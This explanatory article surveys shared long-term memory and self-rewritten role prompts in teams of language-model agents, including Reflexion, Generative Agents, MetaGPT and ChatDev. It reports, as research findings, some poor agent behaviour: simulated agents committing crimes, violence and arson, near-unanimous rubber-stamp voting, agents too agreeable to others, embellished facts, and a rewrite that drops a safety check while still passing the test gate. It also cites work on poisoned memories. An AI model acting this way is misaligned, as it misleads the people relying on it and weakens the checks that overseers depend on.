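# Shared long-term memory and self-rewritten roles in teams of language-model agents

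## How language-model agents store experience and define roles

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, chooses an action or a call to a software tool, receives the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Developers often have several agents work as a team, with one writing code, for example, and another testing it. Since 2023, researchers have given such teams a memory that outlasts a single task and a way for agents to rewrite the text that defines each member's role. Nearly all of these systems change only text and leave the language model itself unaltered.

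### Why a team meets the same bug twice

An agent runs on a language model, called its backbone model. The model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers, called weights, which ordinary use does not change. Any other information the model needs must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. For an agent, that text includes the task, the messages and tool results so far, and a role prompt, the standing instructions that define the agent's job, skills and rules. A tester's role prompt might read: "You are the tester. Try every function on unusual inputs before you approve it."

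Suppose a coder agent and a tester agent are asked for a function that averages a list of customer ratings. The tester tries an empty list, the program divides by zero and crashes, and the coder adds a check. This exchange stays in the context window only until the task ends. A week later, they are asked for a function that averages a list of delivery times. The coder makes the same mistake, and the tester has to catch it again.

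*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls language models "inherently stateless". Each call starts from the same weights plus whatever text the surrounding program supplies, so a crash last week has no effect on today's call unless something preserved a trace of it. Further training could add that experience to the weights, but training is expensive and can distort what the model already knew. The alternative is a memory store, a set of records that the system keeps outside the model and can read in later tasks. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between implicit memory, which is held in the weights, and explicit memory, which a system can query and update without retraining. People can also read and correct stored records directly.

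### The life of a record

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), a study of repairing poisoned agent memories, describes a common design that splits each record into a key (the earlier request) and a value (its solution). For the coder and tester, the key might be "write a function that averages a list of ratings" and the value "first version crashed on an empty list; check the length before dividing".

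An embedding model, a separate neural network, then turns the key into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the delivery-time request arrives, the system embeds that too and compares it with every stored key by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v_q, v_i) = \frac{v_q \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_q$ is the vector of the new request and $v_i$ is the vector of the key of record $i$. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The new request is (0.6, 0.8), the ratings record is (0.8, 0.6), and a record about the colours of a login page is (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the result equals the numerator. The ratings record scores 0.48 +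 0.48 = 0.96, and the login page record scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

In the retrieval step, the system puts the text of the *K* highest-scoring records into the prompt beside the new task, so the coder can see the old crash when it writes its function. The score compares only the requests and doesn't measure whether the stored solution was good. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* multiplies the similarity by a weight between 0 and 1 for each record's importance, while conventional systems treat all records as equally important.

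Records also need upkeep. Huang and colleagues describe Memory-R1, a system in which a single manager agent may add, update, or delete records, or do nothing. If the tester finds that the averaging function also fails on a list of blanks, the manager updates the old record. If the team moves to a library that handles empty lists safely, the manager deletes the record. Other systems keep outdated facts. Zep, for instance, marks a contradicted fact as no longer valid instead of deleting it.

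*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this life cycle as three operations on a memory state $\mathcal{M}_t$. Formation, $F(\mathcal{M}_t, \phi_t)$, turns the tool outputs, plans and feedback from a task ($\phi_t$) into candidate records. Evolution, $E$, merges those candidates with the existing store, resolves conflicts and discards records of little use. Retrieval, $R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, \mathcal{Q})$, selects what to show the agent, given its current observation $o_t$ and its task $\mathcal{Q}$. A system need not run all three at every step, and some retrieve once at the start of a task and write once at the end.

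Hu and colleagues warn that heavy pruning of stored memories can erase rare but essential knowledge, and that merging records can drop the exceptions. For example, a summary about averaging functions could omit the case of an empty list.

### Events, lessons and procedures

A team of agents can store the same crash in different forms. It can record the event, such as which function failed, on what date and on what input. It can record a lesson, such as "always check for empty inputs". Or it can save a procedure, such as a script that runs every new function on an empty list. Surveys call these episodic, semantic and procedural memory, terms borrowed from psychology, though semantic memory also covers ordinary facts.

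A reflection is text in which a model draws a general lesson from records of what happened. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent fails a coding problem three times, retrieves the three failures, notes that it keeps missing the case of an empty list, and stores that sentence for the next attempt. The rule is short and widely usable because it omits the particular events, but this also makes it harder to check later unless the system kept those events as well.

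Hu and colleagues fit these distinctions into a larger taxonomy that sorts agent memory by form, function and dynamics (the three operations above).

| Question | Category | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Form: what carries the memory? | Token-level | Separate, readable units outside the model, usually text |
| | Parametric | Information in the model's weights |
| | Latent | Internal vectors that the model computes with and people cannot read |
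| Function: what is it for? | Factual | Facts about users and the surroundings |
| | Experiential | How past tasks went, as cases, strategies or skills |
| | Working | The state of the task in hand |

Cases, strategies and skills correspond closely to events, lessons and procedures. Most team systems keep token-level experiential memory, and a few use a latent form. Hu and colleagues also do not treat short-term and long-term memory as separate components. They distinguish the two by when a system writes and reads, and say that one store can serve as both.

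### Reflexion

Much of this work builds on the agent introduced in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An actor attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the trajectory, which is the full record of actions, messages and results. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory and score and writes a few sentences on what went wrong. The program adds those sentences to the agent's memory, resets the task and runs the actor again. It keeps only the last one to three reflections to save space in the context window.

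The main trial used ALFWorld, a benchmark in which an agent moves through simulated households by typing commands. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The baseline, which was the same agent restarting without reflections, stopped improving between rounds 6 and 7.

In one printed example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp and failed. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to the order of its search and added that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second try, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug, turned on the lamp there and succeeded. It still dealt with the mug before the lamp, so the useful part of the lesson was evidently the lamp's location, and the diagnosis seems to have helped little.

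For programming tasks the agent wrote its own unit tests, small checks that run a function on chosen inputs. Here Shinn and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. On 50 hard problems in the Rust language they got these results with GPT-4:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
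| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Both | 68% |

Reflection without tests did worse than using neither, because the agent could not tell whether its code already worked and damaged correct programs. Bad tests also hurt performance. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1% against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone, and 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong. On HumanEval, Reflexion scored 91% against 80%, and only 1.4% of the programs that passed its tests were wrong. The value of a lesson therefore depends largely on the evidence behind it. The method also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the researchers stopped after four rounds without progress.

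Reflexion involves one agent, which uses its lessons to retry the same task. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adopts this design for household devices and keeps the limit of three lessons. Carrying a lesson to a different task, weeks later, is harder, and the evidence on whether lessons work better than raw events is mixed. On questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a reflection gained 8 percentage points over showing the agent its latest trajectory alone. But *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that, on a stream of abstract puzzles, agents free to keep, delete or merge their records kept the raw episodes by default and outperformed agents that had to merge. The two results are compatible because writing one lesson for an immediate retry is much easier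 than rewriting a body of lessons after every task for as long as the system runs.

### Private, shared and mixed stores

With two agents there is a further decision: whose memory does the crash go into? Huang and colleagues distinguish three arrangements.

With private stores, only the tester can retrieve the record it saves. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists low noise and a good fit to specialised roles as advantages of this arrangement, and weak reuse of knowledge between agents as a disadvantage. The coder will write the same bug again, though the tester will find it faster. In one shared store, either agent can write the record and both can read it. The coder benefits at once, but it may also have to sort through the tester's notes on test software. Hu and colleagues list clutter, conflicts when several agents write at once, and missing access rules among the problems of simple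 shared stores.

A mixed arrangement gives each agent a private store and the team a common one. In the version that *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes, event records stay private, while the team shares procedures and statistics about the team as a whole. The tester would keep its record of the crash, and the coder would get the empty-list check from the common store. In Collaborative Memory, another mixed system, a write policy sorts each new fragment into the private or the common part, and a read policy limits what each agent may see. A controlling agent can also hand out records to the others, and Huang and colleagues point out that such a controller can be added to any of the three arrangements.

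Agents can also share knowledge by talking. In Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023, characters had separate memories and passed on news in conversation. If the tester only tells the coder to watch for empty lists, the warning lasts only as long as it stays in the coder's context window. If the coder then saves it, the team has two differently worded records, and correcting one doesn't change the other. A shared store holds one copy, so both corrections and mistakes reach every agent. Hu and colleagues report that early teams, whose agents had isolated memories and relied on messages, suffered from duplicated work, fragmented context and heavy message traffic.

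Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, argue that consistency is the most pressing open problem for team memory. Huang and colleagues give an example from a system in which a fast "Talker" answers the user and a slower "Reasoner" updates the common store. The Talker sometimes answered from an outdated entry because the Reasoner had not finished.

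Agents can share memory without keeping it long-term. *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy benchmark, gives its agents private, shared or mixed notes, but wipes everything after each run. Experiments with longer-lived designs such as LatentMem and DecentMem are more relevant to deciding which arrangement suits a team.

### When agents rewrite their own roles

Instead of storing a record, the team could add a line to the coder's role prompt: "Handle empty inputs before you hand over any function." That line would be in the prompt for every task, whether or not it helps, while a record is added only when a new task resembles an old one.

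In role self-optimisation, agents rewrite their own role prompts, or their team's roles, in response to experience or a score. The term does not cover a designer who reads the logs and edits the prompt by hand, even if the resulting wording is identical. It also does not cover training, which changes a model's weights. For example, Multi-Agent Evolve, a system surveyed in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), splits one model into a proposer, a solver and a judge and improves it by reinforcement learning, but the three roles stay fixed.

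Systems that rewrite roles differ first in who or what makes the changes. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), a model with fixed weights rewrites its own guiding text. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate agent to edit the prompts, skills and tools of the agent that does the work. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), team members propose changes, which can add or remove a role or amend a shared "constitution". In *RoleFlow* (2026), a central router inserts, removes, swaps or reorders roles in a chain, one change at a time, and mostly leaves their wording unchanged.

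These systems also differ in the evidence they use to make an edit. RoleFlow's router acts only after a check has rejected the team's answer. HarnessEvolve works from failed trajectories, while the self-rewriting agent sees a balanced sample of successes and failures. MorphAgent relies on scores for the role description itself, such as its clarity and fit to the task. These scores are weaker evidence than results, because an agent with a clear description can still do poor work.

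Some systems keep an edit only if it passes a test. The strictest common form is a held-out gate, in which the system tries the change on tasks it did not learn from and undoes it if the results fall short. Evolve Together compares the current team with the proposed one this way. *Roles with Rails* (2026) requires an edited role to meet format and diversity rules and to raise the task score before it joins the permanent pool. The self-rewriting agent may continue its search from a version that only ties, but it returns a new text only if that text strictly beats the plain agent on the held-out tasks. Otherwise it returns nothing, and the plain agent runs as before. This guarantees improvement only on the held-out tasks. For example, a rewrite that drops the coder's line about empty inputs can pass if none of those tasks contains an empty list.

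## Generative Agents: private memories and self-descriptions in a simulated town

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the earliest systems to rewrite an agent's description from its experience. The system had no gate on these rewrites because its agents had no tasks to pass. The agents are the 25 inhabitants of a small simulated town called Smallville, where they wake up, cook breakfast, go to work and stop to chat. Each runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The researchers wanted behaviour that people would find believable, which could be useful in games or for trying out ideas in social science.

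### A town without a common memory

The researchers wrote one paragraph about each agent's job, character and relationships. John Lin, for instance, runs the pharmacy, loves his family and has known the couple next door for a few years. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and saves each piece as a separate record in the agent's memory stream, a private store of everything the agent experiences. At every time step, the program adds what the agent is doing and can see nearby, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Each record includes the times it was created and last used.

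The agents live in the same world but have no shared memory store. A server tracks each agent's location and the state of objects, such as whether a stove is on, but an agent learns these things only when it is close enough to see them. Each agent's map of the town covers only the places it knows and can go out of date while the agent is elsewhere.

News therefore travels by conversation. When John meets his son Eddy in the garden, the program retrieves John's memories of Eddy and prompts the model to generate what John would say. It then does the same for Eddy with his memories of John. Whatever Eddy learns goes into his own memory stream, and nobody else in town knows it until he or John passes it on.

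Giving each agent its own memory store does not guarantee privacy, because the same software writes every agent's prompts. A study of how rumours spread among generative agents, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), describes "contextual eavesdropping", in which the simulation framework unintentionally leaks private information to an agent.

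### Choosing what goes into the prompt

A memory stream soon outgrows the context window, and summarising all of it gives bland answers. Park and colleagues asked Isabella Rodriguez, an agent who runs Hobbs Cafe, what she was passionate about. Working from a summary of her whole stream, she mentioned collaborating on events and keeping the cafe clean. When given a few well-chosen records instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and planning the Valentine's Day party.

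To choose those records, the program gives every memory a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is created. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The formula allows a different weight for each term, but the researchers set all the weights to 1.

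Before adding the terms, the program rescales each one so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Suppose someone asks Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, about his evening plans, and his stream holds only three memories. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Scaled values (recency, importance, relevance) | Score |
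|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria invited Klaus to a party | 20 | 8 | 0.80 | 0, 1, 1 | 2.00 |
| Klaus is writing his research paper | 1 | 5 | 0.30 | 1, 0.50, 0 | 1.50 |
| Klaus had lunch at Hobbs Cafe | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.84, 0, 0.60 | 1.44 |

The unscaled recency values are 0.9046 for the invitation, 0.9950 for the paper and 0.9801 for lunch. Lunch therefore has a scaled recency of (0.9801 − 0.9046) / (0.9950 − 0.9046), or about 0.84. The invitation has the highest total score despite being the oldest memory. The paper is the least relevant but comes second, because the scores are added together and high recency and importance can offset low relevance.

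Rescaling also makes recency matter far more than the decay rate suggests. After 48 hours, the unscaled value has fallen only to about 0.79, but rescaling always gives the stalest memory 0 and the freshest 1, however close their unscaled values are. The clock restarts at each retrieval, so frequently retrieved memories stay fresh while neglected ones become harder to retrieve.

### Reflections that build on reflections

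Raw observations can mislead an agent even when the program retrieves the right ones. When the researchers asked Klaus which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, the version of him with only observations chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria Lopez, who was also absorbed in research.

The program starts a round of reflection when the importance scores of an agent's latest observations add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It shows the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient questions the model could answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The program then uses each question as a retrieval query, which can bring in older records and earlier reflections. Finally, the model reads the retrieved statements as a numbered list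 and writes five insights, citing the statements that support each one. One of Klaus's insights was that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)".

The program saves each insight in the memory stream with pointers to the records it cites. Because later rounds can cite earlier insights, the pointers form a tree. In the example printed in the paper, observations such as Klaus reading a book on gentrification are at the bottom, and broader statements about him are higher up, leading to the conclusion that he is highly dedicated to research.

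The pointers let a person trace a conclusion back to the events behind it, which the bare lessons described earlier did not allow. But the program doesn't check whether the cited records support the insight. In Reflexion, an evaluator at least marked the attempt as a failure before the model drew a lesson from it. In Smallville, enough notable events trigger a reflection, and no score shows whether it is right. A wrong insight can later serve as evidence for a broader one.

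### A self-description rebuilt from memory

Many of the prompts in Smallville begin with a short paragraph about the agent, including those for planning the agent's day, deciding whether to react to something, choosing a place and writing dialogue. This paragraph works much like a role prompt, except that the program regularly writes a new version from the agent's own memories.

To do so, the program searches the memory stream three times. For Eddy Lin, a 19-year-old music student, the queries would be "Eddy Lin's core characteristics", "Eddy Lin's current daily occupation" and a phrase about his feelings on his recent progress in life. The model summarises the records from each search. The program then joins the three summaries to Eddy's name, age and innate traits ("friendly, outgoing, hospitable") and reuses the result until the next update. In one version, Eddy loves exploring musical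 styles, is working on a composition for his class and wants to spend more hours on it each day.

The name, age and traits stay fixed. Everything else can change, including the facts in the researchers' original paragraph, because these are ordinary records and newer ones may be retrieved instead. Park and colleagues write that an agent's summary and behaviour will evolve as its memory stream fills up. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes the whole architecture as a chain of summarising steps. On that reading, a fact left out of the self-description is also missing from much of what follows, unless another search finds it.

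The description shapes the day's plan, which the model first writes in five to eight blocks and then breaks down into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. The actions produce new observations, which the model uses to write the next description. This is an early form of a role rewritten from experience, but without optimisation. The program doesn't score descriptions against each other, test new versions or go back to old ones.

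This may be acceptable for a simulated person, because people do change, but it would be a problem for a tester in a software team. A few weeks of friendly conversation with the coder could weaken the instruction "try every function on unusual inputs" without anyone deciding to weaken it.

### How believable the answers were

Park and colleagues evaluated individual agents by asking them 25 questions at the end of a two-day simulation about their self-knowledge, memories, plans, reactions and reflections. They compared the full system's answers with those from three reduced versions and from crowdworkers, who watched a replay of an agent's life, read its memory stream and answered in its voice. One hundred evaluators each watched an agent's replay and ranked the five sets of answers to five questions from most to least believable.

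The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method devised for multiplayer games. Two conditions with equal ratings should each win about half of the comparisons between them.

| Condition | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

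All the pairwise differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, the full system would win about 69% of its comparisons with the version that lacks reflection, and about 93% of those with the version that has no memory. They also report a gap of eight standard deviations between the best and worst versions. The standard deviation here is the uncertainty in each rating, which shrinks as more evaluators take part, rather than a measure of how much people's opinions varied.

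Access to stored observations raised the rating most, by 4.43 points. Planning then added 1.24 points and reflection another 3.01. Reflection helped, for example, when Maria had to suggest a birthday present for Wolfgang. Without reflections, she said she did not know what he liked, despite their many conversations. With reflections, she proposed books or software for composing mathematical music.

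The comparison has limits. All the versions answered from memories that the full system had accumulated, so none of the reduced versions had to run for two days with its own handicaps. Park and colleagues think this understates the true differences, which seems plausible. It also means the study measured how agents talk about a past, not how each design would have behaved. The crowdworkers also set a low standard for comparison. The researchers wanted basic competence from them, and replaced four of the 25 sets of answers after a quality check.

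Believability also differs from accuracy. The evaluators could consult the agent's memory stream, but the researchers asked them which answers were believable, and a false detail can sound natural.

### How far news of a party travelled

The researchers planted two pieces of news in the town. Isabella intended to hold a Valentine's Day party at the cafe, and Sam Moore was running for mayor. At the start, only Isabella and Sam knew. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in its memory stream where it had heard the news, so none had guessed or invented it.

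The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other also rose, from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs (0.167) to 222 (0.74). The agents hallucinated six of their 453 answers about acquaintances.

Isabella decorated the cafe with help from Maria, who then invited Klaus, her secret crush. Five of the 12 invited agents came. Of the seven who stayed away, three, including a painter busy with an upcoming show, said they had other commitments. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Those four had heard about the party, but to attend, they evidently also needed the invitation to be in the prompt when the model planned their day.

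This was a single run, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) later ran the same two days three times with an adapted version of the software and a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 12.67 agents knew about the party just before it began and 7.33 attended. In three matching runs, the agents read an article about a swine flu outbreak the night before the party. An average of 10.67 still knew about the party, but only 1.33 attended, and Isabella postponed the event in two of the runs. News of the party therefore spread fairly consistently, but attendance depended heavily on what else the agents had in memory.

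It is unclear how much the spread of the party invitation depended on the memory architecture. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), lead researcher Joon Sung Park said the team had designed nothing at the level of society. He compared the result to a domino effect, in which believable individuals add up to a believable group. But *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) came close to the same numbers with a much simpler model of word of mouth. It used a language model to estimate the chances that an agent passes on an invitation and that an agent accepts one, then simulated the spread on a network in which each agent had about six acquaintances. On average, 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended.

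In the simpler model, the number of agents who heard the news depended strongly on the assumed network. About seven heard it when each agent knew four others, about 19 when each knew ten, and all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone. The figure of 13 therefore seems to reflect who met whom at least as much as how the agents remembered. It also gives a rough idea of how much private stores limited the invitation's spread, since a shared store would have made it available to all 25 agents at once.

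These counts don't show that the town resembles a human one. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of such simulations, found that 8 of 29 papers tested how something spreads through a network, often by comparing it with real human behaviour. Park and colleagues' paper is one of the eight, but it measured the spread without comparing it with human behaviour.

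### Partial recall, embellishment and borrowed interests

The interviews also showed failures of memory. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy, but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom Moreno said he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but remembered he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, "if one is happening". The program had retrieved his plan for the party but not the record of hearing about it.

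The interview method may explain some of this. Choi and colleagues report that the original method retrieved a limited set of records and summarised them before the model answered, which often left out critical information and introduced inaccuracies. When they gave the model up to 1,000 raw records instead, its answers became substantially more accurate. Tom's stream may well have held everything he needed. But the agents' everyday prompts also relied on retrieved and summarised records, so similar gaps could also affect what they did.

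Agents rarely made up whole experiences, but they did embellish. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, apparently because the model's training data contained more about that name than her memories did. If either claim came up in conversation, the listener would store it as something a neighbour had said.

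Another problem was that as agents learned about more places, the model became worse at picking the usual one, even though the agents' memories were accurate. At first, many agents had lunch at the cafe. As some of them learned about a nearby bar, they began to go there for lunch instead, although the researchers had meant it as a place to meet in the evening.

The most important change for self-written roles was in Isabella's interests. Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, even though these ideas didn't fit her character. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues conclude that other agents' interests had shaped hers over time. They suspect that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests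 and may make agents too cooperative.

The memory design could help such a change to last. The system stores each polite agreement as a record, generalises from those records in reflections, and may then retrieve those reflections when it searches for Isabella's core characteristics. Park and colleagues do not trace this process in her case. They also report no answer from her to the same question at the start of the run, so she might have claimed to love literature then too.

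Klaus's printed interview suggests that such change can be uneven. He introduces himself as a sociology student researching gentrification, which matches his description. When asked what inspires him, he lists local politics, medication development, mathematical patterns in nature and the art of two neighbours. Several of these look like things other people in town had told him about. An evaluator who saw only his introduction would have found no drift.

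### Longer runs and protected identities

Two days is a short time to study drift, and Park and colleagues called for longer observation. Most later researchers have changed both the architecture and the length of the run.

Several designs have moved the agent's identity out of the general memory stream. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) argue that core traits become diluted as a single store grows, which leaves an agent too easily influenced by others. They gave two candidates in a simulated mayoral election a separate, handwritten network of facts about their values and beliefs, which the program searched before every action. By the fourth step, these agents recalled their identities better than agents with the Smallville design, with all three underlying language models tested. This is unsurprising, since the program kept supplying the relevant facts. The runs lasted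 only seven steps of one game hour each, so they provide little evidence about dilution over weeks.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a fixed original identity and a current one that it could rewrite. They kept Smallville's trigger for reflection but varied the threshold, in a world where 25 agents competed for water. Over 40 time steps, five agents rewrote their identities when the threshold was 40, two when it was 80, and one when it was 150, the value used in Smallville. A higher threshold mostly gives agents fewer chances to reflect, and many ran out of water and died before the run ended. One agent added the rule "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy" to its identity. Ng and colleagues used one model and one run per threshold, and they stress that a changed self-description does not show changed behaviour. The prompt also displayed the two identities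 side by side, which may have encouraged rewriting.

Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of everyday life with their own architecture in *E2Sim*. They point out that a long run can remain plausible at every step while settling into the same few routines. Evaluators who rank single answers, as those for Smallville did, would be unlikely to notice this repetition.

The largest of these later experiments put ten agents in each of five worlds for 15 days. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave every agent an event log, a diary of reflections and a record of its relationships, along with more than 120 tools and the power to pass laws. Agents could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted them out. The worlds had the same roles, rules and starting conditions and differed only in the backbone model:

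| Backbone model | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 98% of votes in favour of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes and little coordination |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

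The worlds visibly diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues saw the same broad pattern when they repeated each setup. Isabella's habit of agreeing to everything resembles the voting in the Claude world, which was nearly unanimous and fell into a range that the researchers label a rubber stamp. In the Gemini world, agents kept up elaborate shared stories that did not match the recorded state of the world, the kind of error that conversation and diaries could preserve. But all five worlds had the same memory design, so the experiment cannot show how much memory contributed to these outcomes. That would take runs of the same length with the same backbone model and different memory designs.

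## MetaGPT and ChatDev: software teams that carry lessons between projects

The agents in Smallville had no way to tell whether a lesson was right. Software teams have better evidence, because they can run a program and see whether it crashes. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups tried to make teams of role-playing software agents learn from one project to the next. The MetaGPT group proposed that agents rewrite part of their role prompts between projects. The ChatDev group instead gave its agents stores of worked examples and measured the effect. The ChatDev experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing designs within one experiment.

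### MetaGPT: new rules before each project

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) organises a team of agents like a software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect designs the program, a project manager divides up the work, an engineer writes the code and a quality-assurance engineer tests it. Instead of chatting, the agents post documents in fixed formats to a message pool that the whole team can read. Each role prompt gives the agent's name, job, goal and constraints.

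In the main version of MetaGPT, every project starts from scratch. An appendix describes how agents could carry lessons forward by editing their constraints, called the constraint prompt. In an added action called handover feedback, an agent critically summarises the information it received during earlier projects, and the system stores the summary in long-term memory for later updates to build on. Before the next project, each agent reviews this feedback, works out how it could improve and writes the result into its constraint prompt.

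After the crash in the averaging function, for example, the engineer might store the summary "my code failed on empty input" and add a constraint about empty inputs before the next project. The other agents do the same with the messages they received, so each could draw a different rule from the same crash.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that agents can change their constraints but not the formats of the documents they exchange. If the architect's design form has no field for unusual inputs, no agent can add one, even if the crash keeps recurring. The appendix doesn't describe a held-out gate or any other check on a new constraint, or a way to restore the old wording. Because each summary feeds later updates, a mistaken one could affect the rules in many later projects.

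Hong and colleagues describe an "initial implementation" of the mechanism but report no experiment with it, so the paper doesn't show whether it helps. They do report gains of 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP from a different mechanism, "executable feedback", in which the engineer runs its code, reads the errors and tries again, up to three times within one project. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues list "Recursive (self) improvement" among future directions in their conference slides on *MetaGPT*.

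### ChatDev and its benchmark

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a team of agents with a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. The team designs, codes and tests a program in a fixed order of subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask. The instructor says what to do next, and the assistant replies with a solution. They stop after ten rounds, or sooner if two rounds in a row leave the code unchanged. ChatDev's "long-term memory" only carries the solution from each phase into later phases of the same project.

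To test the team, the researchers built SRDD, a set of 1,200 short descriptions of programs in 40 categories. They score the resulting software on three measures. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, such as a "TODO" where a function should be. Executability is the share that compile and run. Consistency is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the description and the code. Quality is the product of the three:

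$$\text{quality} = \text{completeness} \times \text{executability} \times \text{consistency}$$

In the original experiment, ChatDev scored 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.40. None of the three measures checks whether a program gives correct results. A ratings program that always displayed an average of 3 could pass the first two and still resemble its description.

### Turning a finished project into examples

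In December 2023, the same group gave ChatDev a memory that lasts between projects. *Experiential Co-Learning of Software-Developing Agents* (Qian, Dang and colleagues, 2023) splits SRDD into 800 training tasks, 200 tasks for choosing settings and 200 test tasks. An instructor and an assistant first work through the training tasks, and the system records each trajectory as a chain of program versions linked by instructions.

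Saving every step would preserve mistakes, because some steps undo earlier work or break a program that ran. The researchers also argue that agents learn little from single steps, since they could already manage those unaided. The researchers therefore look for shortcuts, which are jumps from one version to a much better one at least two steps later.

To find them, the system merges identical versions, which exposes any loop back to earlier code. It then takes the shortest path from the empty start to the final version and scores each version $s_j$ on it:

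$$\omega(s_j) = \text{sim}(s_j, \text{task}) \times \text{sim}(s_j, s_{\text{final}}) \times c_j$$

Here sim is the similarity between embeddings, and $c_j$ is 1 if the version compiles and 0 otherwise. The table shows a four-step trajectory for the ratings program, using invented numbers.

| Version | State of the program | Similarity to task | Similarity to final version | Compiles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
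| 0 | Empty | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | Window works; averaging function is a placeholder | 0.70 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.56 |
| 2 | Averaging function written; a library import is missing | 0.78 | 0.95 | No | 0 |
| 3 | Import added | 0.79 | 0.97 | Yes | 0.77 |
| 4 | Check for an empty list added | 0.80 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.80 |

Suppose a shortcut must raise the score by at least 0.5. The shortcut from version 1 to version 4 gains only 0.24, so the system discards it. The shortcut from version 2 to version 4 gains 0.80 and qualifies. No agent gave an instruction for that shortcut, so the model compares the two versions and writes one: "Import the missing library, and show a message instead of an average when the list is empty."

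The system then splits the shortcut between two private stores called experience pools. In the instructor's pool, the key is the code of version 2 and the value is the new instruction. In the assistant's pool, the key is that instruction and the value is the code of version 4.

When the team later writes the delivery-time program, the instructor searches its pool for code that resembles the current version and uses the old instruction as an example when writing a new one. The assistant searches its own pool for a similar instruction and retrieves the finished ratings program. By default, each agent gets only the best match.

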